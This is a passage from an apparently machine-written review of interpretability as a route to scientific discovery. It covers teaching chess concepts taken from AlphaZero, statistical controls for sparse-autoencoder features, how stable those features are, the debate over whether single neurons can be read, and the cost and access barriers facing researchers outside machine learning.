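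In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square, e3. AlphaZero first attacked with it, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to e3. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which by the usual count loses three points of material. The sacrifice works because the advanced pawn has weakened Black's king. Without that pawn move, White would be lost. Players know each idea separately, but the combination was unfamiliar. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

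### Did they learn the concepts?

The study had only four players. If the lesson had no effect and the puzzles before and after it were equally hard, the chance that all four would improve is at most one in 16. The comparison by concept looks stronger, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles and a reported standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small. Eight concepts showed gains, three showed no change and two showed losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error must be at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is still reasonable evidence of improvement.

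The cause of the improvement is less clear, because there was no control group. Each player took the second test after practising on similar puzzles, and could have learned only that the obvious move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that practice could have primed players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves. They answer that players at this level already do so routinely, which makes them harder to prime than weaker players. This is plausible, but the first player's rise from zero to five would also be expected if that player had just discovered what kind of move was usually correct. The researchers add that puzzles vary in difficulty and that some players may have overthought.

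Schut and colleagues compared student networks trained on prototypes with student networks trained on random positions, but their study of human players had no such control. They could have shown some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, or tested each player on a concept that the lesson had left out. They chose to cover more concepts instead, because the players had little time and nobody knew in advance which concepts people could learn. They call the result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study.

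Nobody could state the concepts in words. Schut and colleagues argue that any description would sound like existing ideas, and that a new concept might need a new word. Examples avoid this problem, and chess students often learn from sets of puzzles on a theme. The researchers also linked the concept vectors to human-labelled ones, and found that the concept in the queen sacrifice was related to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But they concede that it may not be clear what a concept's examples have in common. Without a description, a coach can pass the idea on only by showing the puzzles, and other players cannot argue about whether it is right.

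### Explanations in words

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, also compare continuations after a good move and a weaker one, but they do not look inside the engine. Their method, BinProp, starts with a language model, which proposes short programs that test a position for some property, such as a lead in material. BinProp keeps the properties that occur more often in winning positions than in losing ones and uses them to explain particular moves.

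An explanation's score depends on whether its property also separates good positions from bad ones that the language model has not seen. Some of the bad positions come from the good continuation with one later move replaced by a mistake, so they look very similar to the good ones. This catches superficial explanations, such as "Black has a pawn on d6". Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1% when asked directly and 29.6% with BinProp, the best of eight language models.

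Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two approaches and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices (95% interval 48.5% to 70.9%). This preference does not show that reading the explanations would improve anyone's play. Many of the properties BinProp describes in words are textbook ideas, such as extra material and having both bishops, whereas the concepts in the AlphaZero study were unfamiliar but not put into words.

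In Go, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, took patterns directly from the network that estimates the winner in KataGo, a free engine. They removed stones from a position and recorded how the estimate changed. For two stones, the joint effect is

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first only}) - v(\text{second only}) + v(\text{neither})$$

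where $v$ is White's estimated advantage. If the four values are 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the pair adds 0.5 beyond what the stones contribute separately. The same calculation extends to larger groups. In sets of ten stones, 80% to 85% of the possible combinations had a negligible effect, so a short list of patterns could account for the estimate.

Professional players found that many of the patterns agreed with their own understanding and a few conflicted with it. The conflicting patterns are the promising candidates for new knowledge, but they could also be errors in the network or the method. The method removes stones, which creates boards unlike those in real games, and the researchers had to correct a bias that appeared when one colour had far fewer stones than the other. Players have to win games with the candidate patterns before they count as knowledge.

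### What Go players learned without interpretability

Go professionals have learned from engines by studying their moves. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of decisions in Go games was fairly stable until a free engine based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

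The review also describes a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues with a comparison group, which the chess study lacked. Players serving in the Korean army had no access to the engine and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Military service may have affected their practice in other ways, but this is better causal evidence than improvement over time alone.

Trends in human play are harder to interpret on their own. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Players now leave more such dependencies open, as strong engines do. The measure peaked in 2016–2019, just after AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat Lee Sedol, but it had been rising since 2008. Cerioli and colleagues note that the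 earlier rise coincided with an older generation of Go programs, but the data cannot show whether those programs caused it.

Even players who improve may be unable to explain what they have learned. *MIT Technology Review*, quoted by towforce (2026) on a computer-chess forum, reported that leading professionals do not understand all the engines' moves. One described learning from the engines as more like developing an intuition than reasoning through each move.

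The Go results show that experts can learn from a stronger program by copying and analysing its moves, so concept vectors are useful for teaching only if they help experts learn faster or learn something different. Schut and colleagues did not compare their puzzles with an equal amount of ordinary engine study. Outside groups cannot easily make this comparison with AlphaZero, because its code and games are proprietary, but they could use Leela Chess Zero, an open reimplementation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies circuit methods to a transformer from that project, and this work could supply concepts for a new teaching study.

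### Why chess is easier than most sciences

Chess players have good reason to learn from a model that plays much better than they do. The margin is even larger in Go. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no person has reached an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. A player $d$ points behind has an expected score of $1/(1 + 10^{d/400})$ per game, so a player rated 3,900 would be expected to win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Few scientific models have such a clear lead over the experts, and single-cell models do not reliably beat even simple baselines. Even in chess, a model's strength can be narrow. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) studies a transformer that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

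Answers can also be checked quickly in chess. Schut and colleagues could treat AlphaZero's moves as the correct answers because a bad plan eventually loses games. In biology, the correct answers have to come from experiments, which can take months. Centuries of chess games also record what people already know, while biological databases have more gaps, such as the labels missing from Swiss-Prot.

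Mathematicians can use a model's results without trusting the model, because they can prove the ideas it suggests. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues trained a network to predict a property of knots called the signature from geometric measurements. They used attribution to find the three measurements that mattered most. From these, the mathematicians in the group formed a conjecture, found counterexamples to it, and proved a corrected version. The network was not better at mathematics than they were, and the theorem holds whether or not they interpreted the network correctly.

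Researchers in a laboratory science could borrow the chess design by using existing measurements. Protein engineers, for instance, could predict which changes make a nanobody more stable in heat, study examples chosen with a model's features, and then predict the effects of new changes. Researchers would check the predictions against measured melting temperatures that neither the model nor the engineers had seen. A second group of engineers could study randomly chosen examples for comparison.

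## When a finding about a model is a finding about the world

A chess player can test an idea from AlphaZero by seeing whether it wins games. A biologist who finds a feature for an enzyme's active site in a protein model has no test that quick, and usually argues that because the model represents X, X is true of proteins. Neuroscientists and linguists reason the same way about brains and speakers.

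A model can encode a property without using it, which undermines some claims about the world but not others. If a probe recovers a protein's flexibility from the activations, the sequence must contain that information, whether or not the model uses it. But the stronger claim that flexibility is important because an accurate model relies on it requires evidence that the model uses flexibility, which the probe doesn't provide.

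The model may also use X when X is an artefact of the data, as the pneumonia network could use the hospital's metal marker. A causal intervention won't reveal this error, because removing a feature for the marker would change the network's predictions, just as removing a feature for a diseased lung would.

In other cases the model predicts well but lacks the mechanism the scientist is looking for. The orbit model predicted planetary motion accurately without Newton's law, and symbolic regression still returned a formula every time. An interpretability method nearly always returns something, so researchers need to know what it returns when the mechanism is absent.

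Hu and colleagues describe two linked cycles of research, one on the model and one on the subject it models, in which a mechanism found in the model is only a hypothesis about the subject.

### Six levels of result

Kendiukhov, who tested attention in single-cell models, has proposed six levels of result for biological models. The examples in the table are not his.

| Level | What researchers have shown | Example |
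|---|---|---|
| 1 | They can decode a biological property from the model | Probes that recover a DNA fragment's length from Pleiades |
| 2 | An internal feature has a coherent biological meaning | Labelled SAE features in ESM-2 |
| 3 | The feature adds information beyond simple baselines and known confounders | ESMC features that predict the broad class of unfamiliar enzymes |
| 4 | Changing the feature changes the model's computation | Motif features that affect contact prediction in ESM-2 |
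| 5 | The result transfers to other data, models or species, or becomes a standalone tool | The fragment-length classifier for Alzheimer's disease |
| 6 | The result predicts an unknown fact, and a prospective experiment confirms it | None yet for protein, genome or single-cell models, as far as is known |

Biohub's laboratory tests of new binding proteins were prospective, but the designs did not come from an interpreted feature. The nearest examples of level six come from outside biology. Lakretz and colleagues used a network's units to correctly predict where people make agreement errors. The knot study used a proof instead of an experiment.

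Kendiukhov thinks that most difficult work begins between levels three and five, and his own results fit this. Attention in single-cell models produced plausible links between genes but failed at level three, because each gene's variance predicted the experiment's results much better than attention did.

Researchers can skip some of the levels. Levels one, two and four concern the model, while the others increasingly concern its subject. Movva and colleagues studied what makes people click on headlines without intervening on a model. They tested their hypotheses on new headlines without the SAE, so level four was irrelevant to their claim. GraphCast's cyclone feature clearly reaches level four, but meteorologists learned nothing new about cyclones from it.

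Hu and colleagues divide the evidence more finely than Kendiukhov, whose fourth level combines three questions that they keep separate: whether the model uses a piece of information, what a component does with it, and how the components depend on one another. They also ask researchers to treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis, since a computation that is invisible in single neurons may be clear in a group of them, and sometimes the reverse. Their most basic principle is that every result depends on how researchers measured it. Activation patching results, for example, can change with how the researcher corrupts the input and scores the effect. These principles are more useful for designing the next experiment on a model, while Kendiukhov's levels are more useful for judging how close a claim is to biology.

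### What links a model to its target

Philosophers of science had studied how findings about a model can be findings about the world before anyone trained an SAE. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan uses the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two types of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races, and the empty squares represented vacant houses. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other type, he moved it to the nearest empty square, and he repeated this until no coin needed to move. The board ended up segregated, even though every coin would have accepted a neighbourhood where most neighbours were of the other type.

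Schelling's model shows that mild preferences could segregate a city, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. The model does not show that such preferences segregated any real city, because institutional racism could have done so instead. Sullivan calls this lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to its target "link uncertainty". Researchers tested the link for Schelling's model only many years later and found limited support for it.

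Sullivan argues that link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it represents, limits understanding more than the model's complexity does. People can learn about segregation from Schelling's model without knowing which programming language it is written in, or whether it runs on a computer at all. If Sullivan is right, interpreting a neural network is not enough to understand proteins or patients. Interpretability can still help, because scientists need to know which features a model relies on before they can test whether those features matter in the world. For example, after Goodfire traced the predictions of Pleiades to fragment length, a laboratory could measure the link.

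Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan overstates how much machine-learning models explain. She classes them as phenomenological models, which are grounded in data but do not give the causal mechanism behind the patterns. In her view, scientists don't know the mechanism that connects the variables, and she calls this lack of knowledge mechanism uncertainty. Kepler's ellipses are a good illustration because they describe the planets' orbits without explaining what causes them.

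The two accounts lead to different next steps for the Alzheimer's marker. Testing the classifier on more patients from more hospitals would reduce link uncertainty, which might be enough for a doctor who wants a test. A drug developer would need to know why the fragments change length, and a larger study of the same classifier wouldn't explain that.

Other philosophers have mostly asked what makes an explanation of the model itself a good one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps also match. A cross-layer transcoder can match only the outputs if it computes in one step what the model computes in two. They also argue that we should expect some connection between a model and the world, because training data contain regularities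 that come from nature, and a model generalises to new data to the extent that it learns or approximates them. This argument has limits, since the orbit model predicted orbits in new solar systems without learning Newton's law.

Researchers can explain a model thoroughly and learn nothing about its subject. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should study networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking them into parts and manipulating the parts. Their example is the image model CLIP, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on the apple. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to text about it, which explains the mistake. This finding is useful to anyone who wants to deploy CLIP, but it doesn't add to our knowledge of apples.

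### Controls

A scientist can rule out some of these failures by repeating the analysis on a network with random weights, as Simon and Zou did with ESM-2. Scores averaged over a whole SAE are often too coarse for this comparison. The input data may already have a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves, so an SAE can find tidy features in a network that has learned nothing. Comparing particular features is more informative, since only the simplest features in ESM-2 also appeared in the randomized network.

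Baselines should include both simple statistics and other sources of the same knowledge to show whether the model was needed. Kendiukhov warns that a single-cell model may seem to have learned a gene's function from cell data when a model trained only on protein sequences would contain the same information.

Researchers can easily overlook the need to account for gene activity and annotation when testing whether a feature represents a pathway. Suppose a feature responds most strongly to 50 genes out of 20,000, and four of them belong to a pathway of 200 genes. The overlap expected by chance is $50 \times 200 / 20{,}000 = 0.5$ genes, so the feature appears eight times enriched for the pathway, with a p-value of about 0.002. But if the feature simply responds to highly active genes, and 160 of the pathway's genes are among the 2,000 most active, the expected overlap is $50 \times 160 / 2{,}000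 = 4$, the same as the observed overlap. The feature should therefore be compared with random sets of equally active genes. These sets should also be equally well annotated, because databases contain more labels for the genes that biologists have studied most.

Testing a finding on an independent cohort helps rule out patterns that exist only in one data set. The test is more convincing if researchers fix their measures and thresholds before they see the new data, and if the data come from a different laboratory, since two groups of patients from one clinic can share an artefact.

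Interventions need their own controls. Setting a feature to zero, or to ten times its usual value, can put the network into a state that never occurred in training, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to the feature's normal function. GraphCast's hurricane grew out of control at the highest setting, but that is weak evidence about real storms or how the model normally forecasts them. Kendiukhov suggests comparing several interventions, such as copying values from real inputs or keeping the altered activation within the region that real inputs occupy, and trusting the conclusions that hold under all of them.

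### How many matches does chance produce?

Researchers who label SAE features compare thousands of features with hundreds of concepts. Comparing 10,000 features with 500 concepts takes 5 million tests. If a p-value below 0.001 counts as a match, about 5,000 matches would be expected by chance even if no feature were related to any concept.

These matches would be spread widely. Each feature has 500 chances to match something, and if the tests are independent, the probability that it matches at least one concept is

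$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$$

About 3,900 of the 10,000 meaningless features would therefore receive a label, and a researcher could wrongly report that 39% of the features were interpretable. Simon and Zou avoided this error by requiring a high $F_1$ score in two separate sets of proteins.

Real data can be worse than this calculation suggests. Neighbouring residues in a protein resemble each other, so a test that treats a million residues as a million independent observations gives p-values far too small. Setlur and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by shuffling each feature's firing positions.

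The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Movva and colleagues used. It divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here would lower the usual 0.05 to one in 100 million. This makes even one false match unlikely, but it also rejects many weak but real ones. An easy alternative is to repeat the test on new data. Of the 5,000 chance matches, only about five would pass the same threshold again.

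Researchers running a search usually care about the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of their findings that are false. In this example, chance would account for most of the matches in a study with 6,000, but only about one in ten in a study with 50,000. A researcher who plans to test each candidate in a laboratory can decide what rate to accept.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are one way to control this rate. Statisticians developed them for problems such as choosing among many genes, and Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to SAE features. Each feature gets a fake twin, called a knockoff. The twins have the same correlations with one another and with the other real features as the originals have, but a computer generates them without using the outcome, so any importance a twin appears to have is spurious.

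The researcher then fits one regression that predicts the outcome from the features and their twins together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight on feature $j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ is the weight on its twin, the feature's score is

$$W_j = \lvert \beta_j \rvert - \lvert \tilde{\beta}_j \rvert$$

A useful feature should beat its twin and get a large positive score. A useless one is as likely to lose as to win, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. This symmetry is what makes the method work. The number of features with scores below $-t$ is an estimate of how many useless features have scores above $t$ by luck. The researcher chooses the smallest threshold $t$ for which

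$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W_j \ge t} \le q$$

where $q$ is the false discovery rate she will accept. The extra 1 makes the estimate slightly cautious.

Enkhbayar used an SAE with 32,768 features for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to find which features help tell positive film reviews from negative ones. He kept the 512 most active features and ran them on 4,096 sentences. With $q$ at 0.1, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features had scores of −0.158 or lower, because $(1+11)/129$ is 0.093 and a twelfth would have raised the ratio above 0.1.

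The guarantee holds only if the twins imitate the real features well. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, but SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero, so the 10% rate is only approximate. His conclusion that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations does not follow, because the regression may divide the weight between two features that carry the same information, so that neither passes. Useless features are also expected to produce some strongly negative scores, so such scores are not evidence that a feature is misleading, contrary to what he suggests.

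Knockoffs can make a list of candidates more reliable, but they only test whether a feature is associated with the outcome. They can't show that the model uses the feature, and they would select the metal marker in the X-rays. The version that Enkhbayar used also needs more observations than features, so it would suit a dataset with thousands of headlines and a few hundred features, but not one with 81 blood samples and 2,478 measures of fragment length.

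### Different SAEs, different features

Even a feature that passes a statistical test may depend on the SAE that produced it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations with different random starting weights. For an SAE with 131,000 features on one part of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across starting weights. They saw the same problem in three language models and several types of SAE. The popular top-k type was less stable than the classic type with a sparsity penalty, even at the same sparsity. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

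Some features are much more stable than others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that a feature similar to each one would reappear in a separately trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

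However, the unstable features as a group covered the same small region of activation space each time, so they were not just noise. Any two arrows that are not parallel can describe a flat plane, so two SAEs may find the same plane and share neither arrow. A biologist could then make a reliable claim about the plane but not about either feature. The nine features for fragment length in Pleiades may be an example, since they all described one curve.

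In an ordinary search for new biology, it helps to train several SAEs and see which features recur, especially among unlabelled features, which may or may not be undiscovered biology. If protein models resemble language models in this respect, an unlabelled feature that appears in one SAE out of ten is a poor candidate for months of laboratory work. Instability matters less to a social scientist who only wants ideas to test, although another SAE would probably suggest a somewhat different list.

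The size of the dictionary also affects what a feature means. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how reliably a feature responds to inputs like the ones that define it. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that scored very well for interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. People judged a sample of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature, without knowing which texts were generated. They rated 79% of these indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of real examples, so the features had failed to respond to suitable texts.

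Average sensitivity fell as the dictionary grew in all seven types of SAE tested. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature does not respond when a more specific one does. For instance, a feature for mathematics may not respond to algebra because algebra has its own feature. Tian and colleagues could test only features that occur fairly often and still respond to shortened texts. This excluded 79% of the features in the largest SAEs, so the full extent of the problem is unknown.

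If a zinc-binding feature doesn't fire on a protein, that is therefore weak evidence that the protein doesn't bind zinc. Comparing how often a feature fires in two groups of patients can also mislead, if a more specific feature fires instead on the cases in one group.

### Which parts of a finding carry over to other models

Retraining the model itself raises the same question on a larger scale. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that two models could share a mechanism in several senses. They might have components that do the same job, develop at the same stage of training, sit in the same place, connect to other components in the same way, or have similar patterns of weights.

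Trott trained no new models but compared nine separately initialised copies of each of four small Pythia models, looking for attention heads that mostly attend to the previous word or word-piece. These heads appeared at about the same time in every copy, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, but their positions in the network varied much more. A claim that such models learn to look back one word would therefore hold for all the copies, but a claim about a particular head would not. Hu and colleagues cite similar evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly constant while the components that carry it out change.

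Scientists who use a model to learn about its subject, such as proteins, have most reason to care about findings that recur in every separately trained copy, because an accident of one training run isn't a fact about that subject. Recurrence isn't enough to establish such a fact, though, because Trott's copies all learned from the same text, and copies of a biological model trained on the same data would share any fault in it.

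### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but in 2026 several of them began to doubt this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and used the neurons directly to trace circuits.

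On 15 October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made a much bolder claim in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that most apparent mixing of concepts in neurons comes from what he calls recursive generalisation. In this process, a neuron comes to respond during training to new inputs related to the ones it already responds to. One neuron came to respond to "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 work on circuits in image models that made one neuron famous for responding to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. It also responds to foxes and the corners of pool tables but not, Hindustan Times reported, to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

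His evidence from language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes his estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata worked on at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL.

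The model, the tools and the method of counting all changed between the 1.7% and 90% figures, as thezvi notes, so the two can't be compared directly. Cammarata's recent check of 500 random neurons in GPT-2 XL comes closest to a fair comparison. He judged about 70% of them to have one main meaning. The sample size gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points, but there is more uncertainty about what counts as one meaning.

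Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disagrees on this point. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look mixed to him. He also worries that researchers could understand some of what a neuron does without any guarantee of a complete picture, since neurons may do something different in combination. Cammarata calls his own view a working hypothesis, and a technical paper with the details had not yet appeared when the dispute began. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

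Some of the disagreement is about how hard to look for a common theme among the inputs that activate a neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to strings of seemingly random characters and some Bengali. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words. This is a real discovery about the neuron, but a persistent observer can find a theme in almost any collection of inputs. A theme should therefore count only if it predicts the neuron's response to new inputs, including those that activate it weakly.

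If Cammarata is right, a biologist could study the model's own neurons without training an SAE. Two laboratories with the same model would examine the same units, and neither would lose information in an SAE's reconstruction. If Nanda is right, a neuron's label would cover its main function and leave out the offshoots. That might be acceptable for a broad survey of a model, but an offshoot could be what matters in a rare protein family or an unusual patient.

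Simon and Zou found far fewer interpretable neurons than interpretable SAE features in ESM-2, but this may not count against the single neurons that Arora and Cammarata study. Those neurons are inside the MLPs, whereas Simon and Zou examined the numbers that each layer passes on. Simon and Zou also used the smallest ESM-2 model, and Cammarata expects neurons to become narrower and easier to recognise as models grow. A protein biologist could settle the question for her field by repeating the comparison with Swiss-Prot on the MLP neurons of a large protein model, and again on the same model with its weights shuffled.

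## What keeps researchers outside machine learning from using these methods

Most interpretability methods need a model's weights or activations, but companies that sell the strongest language models usually return only text. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by interpretability researchers, lists this lack of access among the obstacles to practical use. It affects linguists and social scientists more than biologists, because the biological models ESM-2, ESMC, Evo 2, Geneformer and scGPT are all free to download.

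### Getting inside a model

Researchers can use a downloaded model only if they have the hardware to run it. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, note that a language model with 530 billion parameters takes up a terabyte of graphics-processor memory, so it has to run across many processors. They also surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that, of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Much better open models were available, so the researchers attribute part of the gap to engineering and infrastructure.

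One remedy is to let many researchers share one running copy of a model. A researcher writes an experiment on her own computer with NNsight, a software library. For example, she might set three neurons in the middle of a language model to a high value. Instead of running the experiment immediately, NNsight records the steps in a small file, which lists the activations to read, the calculations to make and where in the model to put the results. The file goes to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a computing service supported by the US National Science Foundation, where the model is already loaded. The server inserts the steps into the model's run and returns only the values she asked to save.

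In tests on models of up to 66 billion parameters, activation patching ran faster through NDIF than on the researchers' own cluster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. For smaller models, network delay outweighed the gain. NDIF can't give researchers access to the internals of proprietary models unless their owners adopt it.

Medical researchers have a further problem, because the service receives the input data along with the experiment. Privacy law and consent forms often forbid hospitals from sending patients' genomes or notes to an outside server. Sending activations instead might not help, since they retain much of the information in the input. A hospital could install NDIF's free code on its own machines, but it would then need the hardware and engineers that the service is meant to replace.

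Hosted interfaces require less skill. Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up features from released SAEs, try them on their own sentences and steer the model. According to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, ESMC is available on a platform that needs little setup and as a download under a licence that permits almost any use. The platform blocks keywords and sequences that correspond to controlled pathogens and toxins, so a virologist with a legitimate project may have to apply for wider access. Hu, Cheng and colleagues note that the feature values for every protein in the ESM Atlas are already public. A microbiologist can therefore look up a known protein without running the model.

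| Route | What the researcher can do | What she needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Any experiment | Hardware and programming | Open models only |
| NNsight with NDIF | Read and change activations | Programming | Hosted models only, and the data leave the laboratory |
| Neuronpedia | Look up, test and steer features | A web browser | Only the models and SAEs on the site |
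| ESM Atlas | Look up features in catalogued proteins | A web browser, or some programming for bulk data | One fixed set of features |

### What an SAE costs

If nobody has released an SAE for the model, the laboratory has to train one, which takes a great many activations. The space they need is

$$\text{storage} = N \times d \times 4 \text{ bytes}$$

where $N$ is the number of activations, $d$ is how many numbers each contains, and 4 bytes is the usual space for one number. Simon and Zou trained each SAE on 500,000 batches of 2,048 residues, or about 1.02 billion activations of 320 numbers. Storing these takes about 1.3 terabytes per layer. The same number of activations from the largest ESMC model would take eight times as much, because that model uses 2,560 numbers for each residue.

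Language-model SAEs usually train on more data. Most of the SAEs in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, trained on 8 billion tokens.

| Model | Numbers per activation | Activations | Storage for one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | 320 | 1.02 billion | 1.3 terabytes |
| ESMC, 6 billion parameters | 2,560 | 1.02 billion (assumed) | 10.5 terabytes |
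| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 3,584 | 8 billion | 115 terabytes |

At $20 per terabyte a month, storing the activations for one Gemma layer would cost about $2,300 a month. Training an SAE with 131,000 features on those eight billion activations would take roughly 24 hours. That estimate assumes about 1.95 million batches of 4,096 activations, each processed in 45 milliseconds, the speed Lieberum and colleagues reached on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. The disks must also deliver more than a gigabyte per second to keep up. Researchers usually train several SAEs with different sparsity settings, and Lieberum and colleagues found it at least ten times cheaper to store the activations for 10 to 100 days than to compute them again. Their full collection of more than 400 SAEs took about 20 pebibytes of storage and over a fifth of the computation that trained GPT-3.

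Downloading an SAE takes almost no resources by comparison. Biohub's SAE for layer 60 of ESMC consists mainly of two tables of 2,560 by 16,384 weights, which take up 0.34 gigabytes. The model takes up about 12 gigabytes at reduced precision and fits on one good graphics card. But a laboratory that downloads an SAE has to accept someone else's choice of layer, dictionary size and training proteins. Researchers also can't tell from a single released SAE which of its features would reappear if someone trained it again.

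Many university departments could train small SAEs. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports training one on a language model in about 24 hours with a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and one on an image model in about 12 hours with two gaming graphics cards. Setlur and colleagues used four A100s and only 50,000 proteins, a hundredth of Simon and Zou's sample.

Judging an SAE's quality takes more expertise than training one. Lieberum and colleagues note that researchers don't agree on a reliable measure of it, so a newcomer can't just check a score. Orgad and colleagues add that users need a deep understanding of model internals and specialised software, and that people outside the field rarely adopt the methods when simpler ones exist. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) says that scientists often lack training in machine learning, while machine-learning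 researchers lack introductions to biology, chemistry and physics written for technically able newcomers.

The standard plots are hard for non-experts to interpret. One of the most common shows the output of the logit lens, which takes an activation from a middle layer, applies the model's final step to it, and lists the words the model would predict if it stopped there. *PatchLens* (2026), a project to teach non-experts about language models, found that participants couldn't relate the plot's axes, layer depth and word position, to what was happening inside the model. Some became less confident that they understood language models, even though they engaged well with the tool. *PatchLens* also warns that a plot doesn't show how far its conclusion extends. A biologist could easily mistake a patching result, which describes the model, for a claim about the protein.

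### Software written for text

The logit lens is also an example of a language-model tool that can't always be used in other fields. It produces readable words because a language model predicts words. In a protein model, the same calculation gives probabilities for amino acids, which a biologist can interpret. But in a single-cell model it gives expected levels of gene activity, and a decoder of brain recordings may have no comparable list of outputs.

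According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, TransformerLens, a popular library for mechanistic interpretability, handles only transformer-based language models, whereas NNsight handles any network written in PyTorch, the most common programming framework for neural networks. NNsight lets researchers read and change a network's activations, but they often still need to redesign the experiment itself.

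Patching, for instance, needs two inputs that match except in one respect. The prompts about France and Italy line up word for word, but two cells can differ in the activity of thousands of genes. Geneformer also lists each cell's genes in order of relative activity, so the tenth gene in one cell's list is usually not the tenth in another's. The same object can fall on different image patches in two photographs. Brain recordings are even harder to match, because each animal's recording comes from different neurons.

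Researchers may also need to change the scoring and the training. For example, Simon and Zou redefined recall for proteins, Donhauser and colleagues rescaled the activations of their microscopy model, and the developers of PairSAE compressed its table of pairs. Each change required someone who understood both the model and the biology. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists poor scaling across models and domains among the field's critical challenges.

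### Naming the features

Only someone who knows the subject can judge whether a feature's label is right. If an expert spent ten minutes on each of the 16,384 features in Biohub's sparse autoencoder, the job would take about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. Laboratories therefore leave most of the labelling to language models, as Biohub did.

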